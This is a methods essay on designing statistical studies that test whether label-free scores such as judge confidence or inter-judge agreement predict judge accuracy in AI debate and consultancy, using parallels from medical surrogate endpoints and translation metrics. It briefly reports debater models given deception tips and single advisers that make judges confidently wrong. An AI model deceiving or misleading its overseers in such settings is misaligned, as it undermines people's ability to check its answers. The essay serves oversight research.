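# Statistical design for testing whether label-free proxies predict judge accuracy in AI debates

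## Background: debates, judges and scores computed without an answer key

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, picks the answer that seems right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving reliable feedback to a system that knows more, or can do more, than its supervisor.

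In the original game, both debaters see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each debater tries only to win. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's advocate points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the opponent replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point but can weigh both. The scheme depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question. Experimenters therefore want to know the judge accuracy, the share of judgments that are correct. A judgment is one judge's verdict on one question.

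### Debate and consultancy in the laboratory

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates with people in every role. The questions tested comprehension of science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long, which only the debaters could read. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotations, highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round the judge gave a probability for each of the two answers and chose whether to continue. Judges scored higher for putting more probability on the correct answer and lost a little for every extra round. Under this scoring rule, they did best on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believed.

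An accuracy figure for debate means little without a baseline, and the usual baseline is consultancy, in which the judge talks with a single adviser. The adviser argues for one of the two answers and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. Debate and consultancy are both protocols, meaning procedures for informing the judge. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's length limits so that the judge had as much text per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which one system tries to please one person and no opponent points out its errors. Judges in their experiment were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

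### Questions with no answer key

Those percentages could be computed because the correct answers were already known, but the questions for which people most want debate have no answer key. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, explain that debate is for problems with no other source of truth, since developers who had one would train on it directly. They add that without one, nobody can measure whether a debate produced the correct answer. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy, which is hard to grade for a reader who does not understand the underlying science or its implications.

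Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, staged debates on moral dilemmas and on contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. These questions have no answer key, so they could not compute judge accuracy and instead reported win rates, or how often the judge picked a given debater's answer. A win rate measures persuasion, and it rises by the same amount whether the answer the judge picked is true or false.

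Human approval cannot replace the missing answer key either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) singles out tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Approval on such tasks does not show that an answer is correct. Training a system to win approval makes the problem worse, because the system will tend to keep the errors that reviewers miss. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a developer could use to show that a debate-trained system is safe. The argument assumes, among other things, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough, and it excludes questions that involve value judgements.

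Questions of value may not have correct answers. Irving and Askell suggest defining the correct answer as the one a person would give after shedding biases, with all relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, though they add that it is unclear whether this ideal is well defined for actual people. For someone who rejects the ideal altogether, accuracy has no meaning on pure value questions, but it still applies to many policy questions, because they depend partly on facts that nobody has yet established.

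### Testing a proxy where the answers are known

A label-free proxy is a score that is computed without the correct answers and is meant to indicate whether judgments are correct. The simplest example is the judge's stated confidence, and another is agreement among several judges of the same question. Either might track accuracy well, badly or not at all, and intuition is a poor guide to which. Irving and Askell would like to pick out good judges using filters that need no source of truth, but they note that experimenters need one to find out whether a filter works.

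That remark contains the validation strategy. Its steps are these:

1. Researchers collect questions whose answers they know and the judges do not.
2. Judges follow a debate or a consultancy on each question, give a verdict, and supply whatever else the proxy requires, such as a confidence rating.
3. Someone without access to the answer key computes the proxy scores and fixes them.
4. The researchers open the key and mark each judgment correct or incorrect.
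5. They compare the scores with the marks.

The blindness in step 3 matters because computing a proxy involves small decisions, such as which debates to discard as botched, how to treat a judge who skipped the rating, and where to set a cut-off. An analyst who can see the marks will be tempted to make these decisions in the proxy's favour, perhaps without noticing. Judges also need some shielding from the answers. Michael and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every debate so that judges could learn from their mistakes, which suited their purpose. In a test of confidence as a proxy, this practice could inflate the result, because judges who have received feedback dozens of times may estimate their own accuracy better than judges of value questions, who never receive it.

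Forecasting offers a precedent, because forecasters also face questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) scored language models on logical consistency, which can be measured before a question resolves. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. The paper then compared each forecaster's consistency with its accuracy on resolved questions, 242 from prediction platforms and 1,000 written from news articles. More consistent forecasters were more accurate. Some checks tracked accuracy very closely and others gave little signal, which is a good reason to test proxies one at a time. The paper also released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve only in 2028. Altering a forecaster to make it more consistent did not make it more accurate,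 so a proxy can be a fair indicator of accuracy even when optimizing for it doesn't improve accuracy.

In debate research, the closest match to a value question with an answer key is a controversial claim whose answer can be checked. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on such claims, including some about COVID-19. A relationship between a proxy and judge accuracy that holds on these claims may not hold on questions without an answer key, and this uncertainty matters a lot when choosing questions.

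### What the data look like

A validation study produces a table with one row for each judgment. In the invented example below, three judges each answer four questions, half after a debate and half after a consultancy. Confidence runs from 50 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty).

| Question | Judge | Protocol | Verdict | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Ruth | Debate | A | 80 | Yes |
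| Q1 | Omar | Consultancy | A | 65 | Yes |
| Q1 | Ines | Consultancy | A | 95 | Yes |
| Q2 | Ruth | Debate | B | 75 | Yes |
| Q2 | Omar | Consultancy | A | 55 | No |
| Q2 | Ines | Debate | B | 90 | Yes |
| Q3 | Ruth | Consultancy | B | 70 | No |
| Q3 | Omar | Debate | B | 60 | No |
| Q3 | Ines | Debate | B | 95 | No |
| Q4 | Ruth | Consultancy | B | 85 | Yes |
| Q4 | Omar | Debate | B | 70 | Yes |
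| Q4 | Ines | Consultancy | A | 90 | No |

Everything up to the confidence column would also exist for a question with no key. Only the last column would be missing.

Seven of the twelve judgments in the table are correct. Average confidence is 80 for the correct judgments and 74 for the incorrect ones, so confidence seems to be slightly informative about correctness. But the judgments are not independent, because learning whether one is correct helps a good deal in guessing whether another is. Ruth and Omar both got Q3 wrong, which suggests that something about the question misleads people and that Ines is likely to get it wrong too. Without Q3, judge accuracy would be seven out of nine. Judgments by the same judge are also linked. Ines's confidence is always 90 or 95, whether she is right or wrong.

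Real data have the same structure. Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies from a pool of 19 participants. They drew several questions from each story and held more than one debate on some questions. Their statistical tests assume independence, which they acknowledge is not strictly true, and they report robustness checks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues removed one source of dependence by having each participant evaluate only one debate. Their 507 human decisions still cover at most 100 questions within ten topics, about five decisions per question.

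### Four statistical ideas

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. At 1 they rise together exactly along a line, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and at −1 one falls exactly along a line as the other rises. In the invented table, the correlation between confidence and correctness is about 0.22, but it would be about 0.69 without Ines. A correlation that changes this much when one person is removed is not yet very reliable.

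The *standard error* measures that fragility. It is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study many times with new questions and judges. It shrinks as they collect more independent information. With ten more judges on Q3, researchers would have ten more rows and learn a lot about Q3, but very little about how confidence behaves on other questions. An analysis that treats every row as independent will therefore usually give too small a standard error.

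A *confidence interval* uses the standard error to give a range of plausible values. (It is unrelated to the judge's confidence.) Analysts usually build it so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. In one condition of a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges read a debate on one subject and then answered a question about a related one. About 58% answered correctly, with an interval from 49% to 67%. Guessing would give 50%, so the result is compatible with both a useful effect and no effect. The researchers calculated this interval by resampling whole topics rather than single judgments, which accounts for the links between judgments on the same topic.

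*Power* is the probability that a study detects a relationship of a given size if the relationship exists. Researchers calculate it before collecting data. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, though the effect they were studying concerned protocols and prior beliefs rather than proxies. Power depends on the size of the relationship as well as the size of the study, so a study with ample power to detect a strong relationship may have little power to detect a modest one. When a low-powered study finds no relationship, the data cannot show whether the proxy is useless or the study was too small.

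### Three uses for a proxy

People may use a proxy to decide which verdicts to trust, which questions to trust, or which protocol to adopt. A proxy that works for one of these uses may not work for the others, so a study needs to decide early which use it is testing.

A laboratory that wants to know which verdicts to trust would keep the judgments with high scores and send the rest to further judges or discard them. Carro and colleagues tried this with human confidence ratings. Keeping only judgments with a confidence of 85 or more raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but left just over a quarter of the judgments.

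Deciding *which questions to trust* requires a score for each question, such as the share of judges who agree on its answer. Irving and Askell describe giving up as the most powerful intervention available, meaning that developers can stop AI systems from pretending to answer the kinds of question that people turn out to judge badly. A proxy could help identify those kinds. Agreement would have failed on the invented data, though, because the judges are unanimous on both Q1, where they are right, and Q3, where they are wrong.

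Choosing *which protocol to adopt* requires only a ranking. Irving and Askell think that findings about which debate structure is better may hold up better as AI advances than findings that a structure is reliable in absolute terms. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compares protocols by how much each favours an agent that tells the truth over one that deceives, which requires knowing which agent told the truth. On value questions, a researcher would have to compare average proxy scores instead. This can go wrong, since Carro and colleagues found that consultancy raised human judges' confidence without making them more accurate. In the invented table, debate beats consultancy on both average confidence (78 to 77) and accuracy (four correct out of six, against three). The proxy therefore ranks the two protocols correctly, but a random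 ranking would also be correct half the time.

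## Choosing between question-level and protocol-level analysis

If a laboratory has already chosen a protocol and wants to know which verdicts or questions to trust, it needs a question-level analysis, which tests whether higher proxy scores go with correct answers under that protocol. A laboratory still choosing a protocol needs a protocol-level analysis, which tests whether protocols with higher average scores have higher judge accuracy. The two relationships can differ in strength and even in direction.

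### The two estimands

An estimand is the quantity that a study tries to estimate. Let S be the proxy score of a judgment, and let C be 1 if the judgment is correct and 0 if it is not. For a protocol p, the question-level estimand is

Q(p) = Corr(S, C), over all judgments under protocol p.

The protocol is fixed here, while the questions and judges are random draws from the populations of interest. A good estimate of Q(debate) supports claims about new questions and new judges of the same kind, but only under the same form of debate. To decide which questions to trust, researchers average S and C over the judges of each question and correlate the averages across questions. They can replace the correlation with another measure, such as AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen correct judgment scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one), without changing what is fixed and what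 is random.

For the protocol-level estimand, let M(p) be the average proxy score under protocol p and A(p) the judge accuracy, both taken over the whole population of questions and judges. Then

R = Corr(M(p), A(p)), over protocols.

Each protocol contributes one pair of numbers, its proxy score and its judge accuracy, regardless of the number of judgments. Twenty thousand judgments under two protocols therefore give only two points, which a straight line always fits perfectly. Researchers who want to apply the proxy to an untested protocol have to treat the tested ones as random draws from a wider population. That assumption is hard to justify because nobody has a list of all possible debate formats to draw from. They can instead treat the protocols as fixed and claim only that the proxy ranked these particular ones correctly. That claim is useful only if the ranking also holds on questions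 without an answer key, since the researchers already know the accuracies on the questions that have one.

A laboratory with two candidate protocols cares mostly about their order. Suppose that M and A follow a joint normal distribution across protocols, and that the laboratory compares two protocols drawn at random. The probability that the one with the higher average score also has the higher accuracy is then

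1/2 + arcsin(R)/π.

When the protocol-level correlation R is 0.3, the proxy picks the better of two protocols about 60% of the time. This rises to about 67% at R = 0.5 and 86% at R = 0.9, so even a correlation that most people would call strong leads to a fair number of wrong choices.

### When confidence works within protocols but not between them

Suppose judges give 100 verdicts after debates and 100 after consultancies, and always report a confidence of 60 or 90.

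| Protocol | Correct at confidence 60 | Correct at confidence 90 | Average confidence | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 42 of 60 (70%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 72 | 78% |
| Consultancy | 10 of 20 (50%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 84 | 66% |

Confidence predicts correctness under both protocols. Verdicts given with confidence 90 are right 20 percentage points more often than those given with confidence 60, and the correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.24 in debate and 0.17 in consultancy. Yet average confidence is 12 points higher in consultancy than in debate, while accuracy is 12 points lower. A researcher who validated confidence within each protocol and then used it to choose between them would pick the less accurate one.

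The reversal occurs because consultancy raises confidence from 60 to 90 in many judgments and because its judges are right less often at both levels. A persuasive adviser with no opponent could plausibly cause both effects. Carro and colleagues found something similar, with consultancy making human judges more confident but no more accurate.

### When a proxy ranks protocols but not judgments

Now suppose that the laboratory compares debates of one, two and three rounds, again with 100 judgments each.

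| Protocol | Correct at confidence 60 | Correct at confidence 90 | Average confidence | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 69 | 60% |
| Two rounds | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 75 | 70% |
| Three rounds | 24 of 30 (80%) | 56 of 70 (80%) | 81 | 80% |

Average confidence ranks the three protocols perfectly, so R is 1. Within each protocol, though, confident verdicts are right as often as hesitant ones, so Q(p) is 0. Perhaps longer debates make judges better informed and more confident, but don't help them tell which of their verdicts are wrong. Confidence would then be a good way to choose the number of rounds, but using it to filter verdicts would discard some without making the rest more accurate.

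Real cases are less extreme, but the pattern is common because averaging reduces noise. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. The models agreed poorly with individual votes, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Yet two of the five put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes did. Two others matched the human order on 30 pairs, and the last matched it on 21, slightly more than the 18 expected by chance. Part of the poor agreement on single contests must come from the voters, since one user's vote is a noisy guide to which response is better.

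The same experiment bears on agreement as a proxy for choosing protocols. The two best judge models reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs of systems that the human votes clearly separated, but both were wrong on one pair, an error that checking their agreement could not detect. Requiring agreement helped with the worst model, which was right on only 7 of its 14 clear conclusions but on 7 of the 8 that matched the best models' conclusions. However, this requirement left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion.

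### Why one pooled correlation mixes the two levels

With all the judgments in one file, it is tempting to compute a single correlation. The law of total covariance shows what that number would contain. (Covariance is correlation before division by the two standard deviations.) With each protocol weighted by its number of judgments,

Cov(S, C) = average within-protocol covariance + Cov(M(p), A(p)).

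In the debate and consultancy example, the average within-protocol covariance is 1.20 and the between-protocol covariance is −0.36. Their sum, 0.84, corresponds to a pooled correlation of 0.13. This is lower than the correlation within either protocol, and a reader can't tell from it alone that the between-protocol covariance is negative.

In the example with one, two and three rounds, the within-protocol part is zero and the between-protocol part is 0.40. Average confidence ranks the protocols perfectly, but the pooled correlation is only 0.06 because correctness varies far more between individual judgments than between protocol averages. Computing the correlation separately under each protocol isolates the question-level relationship. Measuring the protocol-level relationship requires using the protocol averages.

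### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical statisticians have worked on a very similar problem since the 1980s. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) states that between 17% and 78% of trials use one as a primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

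Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, distinguish two requirements. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do well on the surrogate tend to do well on the final outcome, which helps a doctor to manage a patient. Trial-level surrogacy means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the final outcome, which is what a drug developer needs. In debate research, judgments take the place of patients, and comparisons between two protocols take the place of trials. The trial-level measure, as Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, set it out, is

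R²(trial) = 1 − Var(ΔT given the surrogate) / Var(ΔT),

where ΔT is the treatment's effect on the true outcome in a given trial. It equals 1 if the surrogate results account for all the variation in ΔT between trials, and 0 if they account for none.

In breast cancer, pathological complete response meets the first requirement but not the second. The term means that no invasive cancer remains in the tissue surgeons remove after drug treatment. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those who had this response suffered later events such as relapse or death at less than half the rate of those who did not (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the trial-level R² was 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25, so treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably produce longer event-free survival. Critics objected that 12 trials were few and that they compared very different treatments.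 Buyse and colleagues answer that individual-level evidence still cannot replace the missing trial-level evidence. Disease-free survival in one type of early breast cancer met both requirements. Its correlation with overall survival was 0.90 among patients, and its trial-level R² was 0.85, after the analysts excluded one outlying trial.

R² can also be low because the arms of each trial barely differed on the surrogate. In *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer*, a meta-analysis of 12 trials, the treatment arms differed by at most 10 percentage points in complete response, and R² was 0.103 (interval from below zero to 0.379). Debate researchers would face the same uncertainty if their protocols all produced about the same average confidence.

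Buyse and colleagues explain the gap between the levels in three ways, and each has a counterpart in debate:

- A treatment can affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, for example through toxicity. A protocol can likewise affect accuracy without affecting confidence.
- Healthier patients do well on both measures whatever the treatment, which creates an association between them. Easy questions would do the same for confidence and correctness.
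- Doctors who see a poor surrogate result may switch to a more aggressive therapy, which evens out survival between the arms. A protocol that gives extra rounds to hesitant judges could break the link between early confidence and final accuracy in the same way.

The most dangerous case is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. The drug reduced the arrhythmias and was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths. The debate and consultancy example has the same structure, and consultancy corresponds to the drug.

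Their paper also gives formulas for the probability that a new trial will show effects in the same direction on the surrogate and the true outcome, which depends on the size of the effects as well as their correlation. Small effects can differ in direction despite a strong correlation, while large beneficial effects on both can make disagreement unlikely even when the correlation is low. A proxy is therefore less reliable for comparing two slight variations on debate than for comparing debate with a radically different protocol.

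Trial-level surrogacy can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 between effects on progression-free survival and effects on overall survival, based on 10 trials in which patients had only one family of second-line drugs available. In a later analysis of 22 trials, from a period with more treatments, the R² was 0.46. Debate protocols change much faster than cancer drugs, so a protocol-level relationship found with one generation of debaters needs checking with the next.

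In medicine, Manyara and colleagues urge teams that use a surrogate to consider collecting the target outcome too, even in a trial too small to detect an effect on it. As a similar precaution, a laboratory that compares protocols on value questions could easily mix in some questions with known answers.

### Raising agreement without raising accuracy

An experiment with AI judges shows how an intervention can change a proxy without changing its target. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, started from the idea that judges disagree because their scoring instructions, or rubric, are unclear. Five language models from three providers first scored practice items. An editor model, which saw no human ratings, then rewrote the rubric clauses on which the models had disagreed most. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

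On a collection of news summaries, the targeted edits raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092) on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The control edits had almost no effect on agreement. The judges' rank correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021), which rules out a large improvement but not a very small one. If agreement tracked accuracy across rubrics, this correlation should have risen too. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and general dialogue, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with expert ratings improved enough to meet the researchers' preset criteria.

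This probably happened because a vague clause has several possible readings, and an editor who never sees the experts' ratings cannot know which one the experts had in mind. Choosing any of them makes the judges more consistent. A laboratory that treated the two rubrics as rival protocols and picked the one with more agreement would have gained no detectable benefit. The experiment did not test whether the judges were closer to the experts on the summaries where the judges agreed with each other, so agreement might still be a good question-level proxy under either rubric.

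### Segments and systems in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have long used automatic metrics in place of expensive human ratings, and they check the metrics at two levels. Segment-level correlation compares metric scores with human scores for single translations, usually of one sentence. System-level correlation compares the average metric and human scores of whole translation systems.

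The best-known figures concern BLEU, a metric from 2002 that scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human one. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, reported that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 at the system level and below 0.5 at the segment level. These figures describe systems that are now obsolete, but at the time they suggested that BLEU was an excellent guide to the quality of systems but a poor one to that of single sentences.

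BLEU later proved less reliable for comparing systems than its reputation suggested. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that its correlation with human judgment was as high as 0.9 when researchers included many systems of varied quality, but fell markedly among the few best. A handful of outliers accounted for much of the high correlation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found the same weakness in ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE's rank correlation with human judgment was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. The average improvement reported in published papers was half a ROUGE point. When they kept only the pairs closer than that, the correlations dropped to 0.08 and 0.

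A debate study could easily repeat this mistake. If one protocol gives the judge no information, almost any proxy will rank that protocol last, and the correlation across protocols will look strong. Researchers who want to choose between close variants of debate should test the proxy on such variants and report that result separately.

The best metric at one level may not be the best at the other. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked language models that act as evaluators, once by their agreement with people on single responses and once by how well they ranked whole systems. The two rankings differed substantially. A laboratory with several candidate proxies may therefore need one for filtering verdicts and another for choosing protocols.

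"Segment-level" is ambiguous, so debate researchers who borrow the term should know which version they mean. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes three ways to compute a segment-level correlation. Grouping by system correlates scores across sentences within each system, which matches Q(p). Grouping by item correlates scores across systems on the same sentence, then averages over sentences. With no grouping, all the translations go into one correlation, with the mixing described above. The field's main annual competition mostly grouped by item, switched to no grouping in 2021, and reported all three in 2022.

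Later researchers tested these choices with "sentinel" metrics, built to lack information that a good metric needs. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes one that sees only the source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score and cannot identify the better one. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) notes that sentinels revealed possible unfairness in both the ungrouped method and grouping by system. A metric can do well under either method by recognizing hard sentences. A debate proxy could likewise succeed by recognizing hard questions, so Q(p) needs a further analysis that separates the proxy's signal from question difficulty.

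### Comparing protocols on the same questions

A protocol-level analysis is only as good as its estimates of M(p) and A(p), and researchers can improve both by putting every protocol to work on the same questions. Let a and b be the shares of judges who answer a given question correctly under two protocols. Over n shared questions, the variance of the estimated difference in accuracy is

[Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)] / n.

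The last term reduces the standard error because questions that are hard under one protocol are usually hard under the other. Suppose a and b each have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between them is 0.6. With 100 shared questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 percentage points. With a separate set of 100 questions for each protocol, it would be 4.2 points, despite using twice as many questions. The same formula applies to the difference in average proxy scores.

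Using the same questions for both protocols also removes a source of bias. If the debates had easier questions than the consultancies, judges would be both more confident and more accurate after debates. The proxy would then appear to rank the protocols correctly when it only reflected question difficulty. Judges should not see the same question twice, because they would remember it. Each question should therefore go to different judges under the two protocols, and every judge should work under both.

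Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared paired and unpaired designs on six sets of translation data and found the paired design generally better. This advantage isn't mathematically guaranteed, because it depends on the covariance. They also warn that comparing systems on metric scores alone gives a biased answer. To correct the bias, they take the average difference in metric scores over a large unrated sample and adjust it using a small sample that people have rated. The share of human ratings this saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric and human differences, so a correlation of 0.3 would save about 9%. On value questions, nobody can supply the small rated sample, so the bias remains.

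Pairing does not increase the number of protocols, however. Even a perfectly executed comparison of debate and consultancy gives only one difference in average confidence and one difference in accuracy, just as a single medical trial gives one treatment effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome. Younes, Claude and Paoletti (2021), in *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses*, explain that one trial is enough to estimate the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients, but estimating the trial-level relationship takes several. The power calculation determines how many protocols a debate study needs.

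### Choosing what to resample

Researchers often obtain a confidence interval by *bootstrapping*. They draw a new dataset from their own data, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. They recompute the correlation, repeat the process a thousand times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. What they draw determines what the interval means. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, worked through the options for summarization systems and input documents. For a debate study, their options become these:

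| What researchers resample | What they hold fixed | What the interval for R supports |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Protocols | Claims about these protocols on new questions |
| Protocols | Questions | Claims about new protocols on these questions |
| Questions and protocols | Neither | Claims about new protocols on new questions |

To see how much the choice matters, Deutsch and colleagues randomly split both the systems and the documents in half. They computed a 95% interval from one half of each and checked whether it contained the correlation for the other halves. They did this 1,000 times on each of three datasets. At the system level, the intervals contained the new correlation 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only documents, 76% to 81% when they resampled only systems, and 82% to 98% when they resampled both. Most of the uncertainty came from the systems, and resampling only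 documents ignores it.

The intervals that properly reflected the uncertainty were very wide. For one version of ROUGE on a dataset with 16 systems, the interval for the system-level correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could have misordered between 9% and 54% of the system pairs. Few debate experiments compare nearly that many protocols.

Debate studies also have judges, whom researchers should resample along with the questions if they want to generalize to new judges. Q(p) is defined for a fixed protocol, so only questions and judges need resampling. For R, the bootstrap must also resample protocols, which is uninformative when a study has very few. If a study compares only debate and consultancy, half of all protocol resamples contain the same protocol twice, which leaves the correlation undefined. In the other half, the correlation is always 1 or always −1, barring a tie.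 Researchers with only two protocols should therefore resample only questions and judges, report the differences in average score and in accuracy with their intervals, and limit their protocol-level claim to the two protocols they tested.

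## Defining the proxies and collecting the data each one needs

Both levels of analysis need a proxy score S for every judgment. There are four obvious candidates in debate experiments. The definitions below assume that each question has one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Proxy | Score S | Unit | Extra judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Probability the judge gives to the chosen answer | One judgment | None |
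| Agreement | Share of the question's other judges who gave the same verdict | One judgment, or one question after averaging | At least one more judge per question |
| Swap stability | 1 if the same answer wins after the answers trade positions, otherwise 0 | One transcript read by one AI judge, or by a group of people | One per judgment for an AI judge; several more people per transcript for human judges |
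| Repeat stability | Share of K reruns that give the same verdict | One judgment by an AI judge | K per judgment; not feasible with human judges |

### Stated confidence

If a judge gives answer A a probability r, the verdict is the answer with the higher probability, and

S = max(r, 1 − r),

which runs from 0.5 to 1. This takes only one number from each judge, but judges may misunderstand what the number is for. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates between language models about stories from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Michael and colleagues had used. Their human judges entered probabilities in steps of five percentage points, up to 95%. The form did not accept 50%, so every rating implied a verdict. During training the judges also saw a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many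 concluded that the way to maximize it was to be as confident as possible every time. The researchers removed the score, asked for well-calibrated ratings and had the judges spend an hour or two on a calibration game.

An AI judge can state its confidence in words, or researchers can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible replies. If the log-probabilities of replying "A" and "B" are a and b, the probability of A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). The two methods can give different scores, so researchers should choose one in advance and decide how to handle missing ratings. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked a small model for its confidence on 50 graduate-level science questions and got a readable number for only 39, which he describes as a favourable subset.

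Researchers must also decide whether S is the final rating or the change in rating since before the debate. The change looks like a poor choice, because in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* consultancy made some judges who started out wrong more confident in their wrong answers. The filter that Carro and colleagues tried suggests that final ratings carry some information about correctness.

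If the debaters' instructions depend on which answer is correct, they can affect the judge's confidence. Khan and colleagues tried giving the debater with the wrong answer separate instructions that included tips on deception. Judge accuracy rose, usually because that debater admitted to defending the wrong answer. Such an admission makes the judge both confident and correct, so confidence would look like an excellent proxy for accuracy. On a value question, nobody knows which debater should get the separate instructions, so confidence would lose this link to accuracy. Khan and colleagues therefore gave both sides the same prompt.

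### Agreement among independent judges

With m judges on a question, the agreement score of one judgment is

S = (number of other judges with the same verdict) / (m − 1).

The average of S over the judges is the share of pairs that agree, which can serve as a score for the question.

Suppose two judges are each right with probability p, independently of each other. (Here p is an accuracy, not a protocol.) They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

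P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)².

If two judges are each right with probability p, independently of each other, they agree on a binary verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.68 at both p = 0.8 and p = 0.2, but an agreed verdict is right 94% of the time in the first case and only 6% in the second. So we can't infer from the agreement rate alone whether agreed verdicts are usually right. The rate does limit the judges' average accuracy, because exactly one judge is right whenever they disagree. A disagreement rate of 32% puts average accuracy between 16% and 84%.

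Correcting for chance does not remove the ambiguity. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If the correct answer is equally often A and B, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (2p − 1)², which is 0.36 at accuracies of both 0.8 and 0.2. Fleiss' kappa, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) applies to panels of several AI judges, has the same limitation. Both statistics summarize a panel over many questions, so they can be used in a protocol-level analysis but cannot score a single judgment.

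An agreement proxy depends on judges being right more often than wrong on most questions. Researchers can check this on questions with an answer key, but they have to assume it on value questions. They also need questions with an answer key to turn agreement into a probability of being correct.

#### What shared errors add

Real judges are not independent. Suppose each of two judges is right 80% of the time, and their correctness is correlated with coefficient ρ. Then they are both right with probability 0.64 + 0.16ρ and both wrong with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

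| Correlation ρ | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Correct when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 8% | 76% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

As the correlation between judges' errors grows, the judges agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. At a correlation of 1, the second judge adds no information. This is a particular danger in protocol-level analysis, because a protocol that leads all its judges into the same mistakes will have a high average agreement score.

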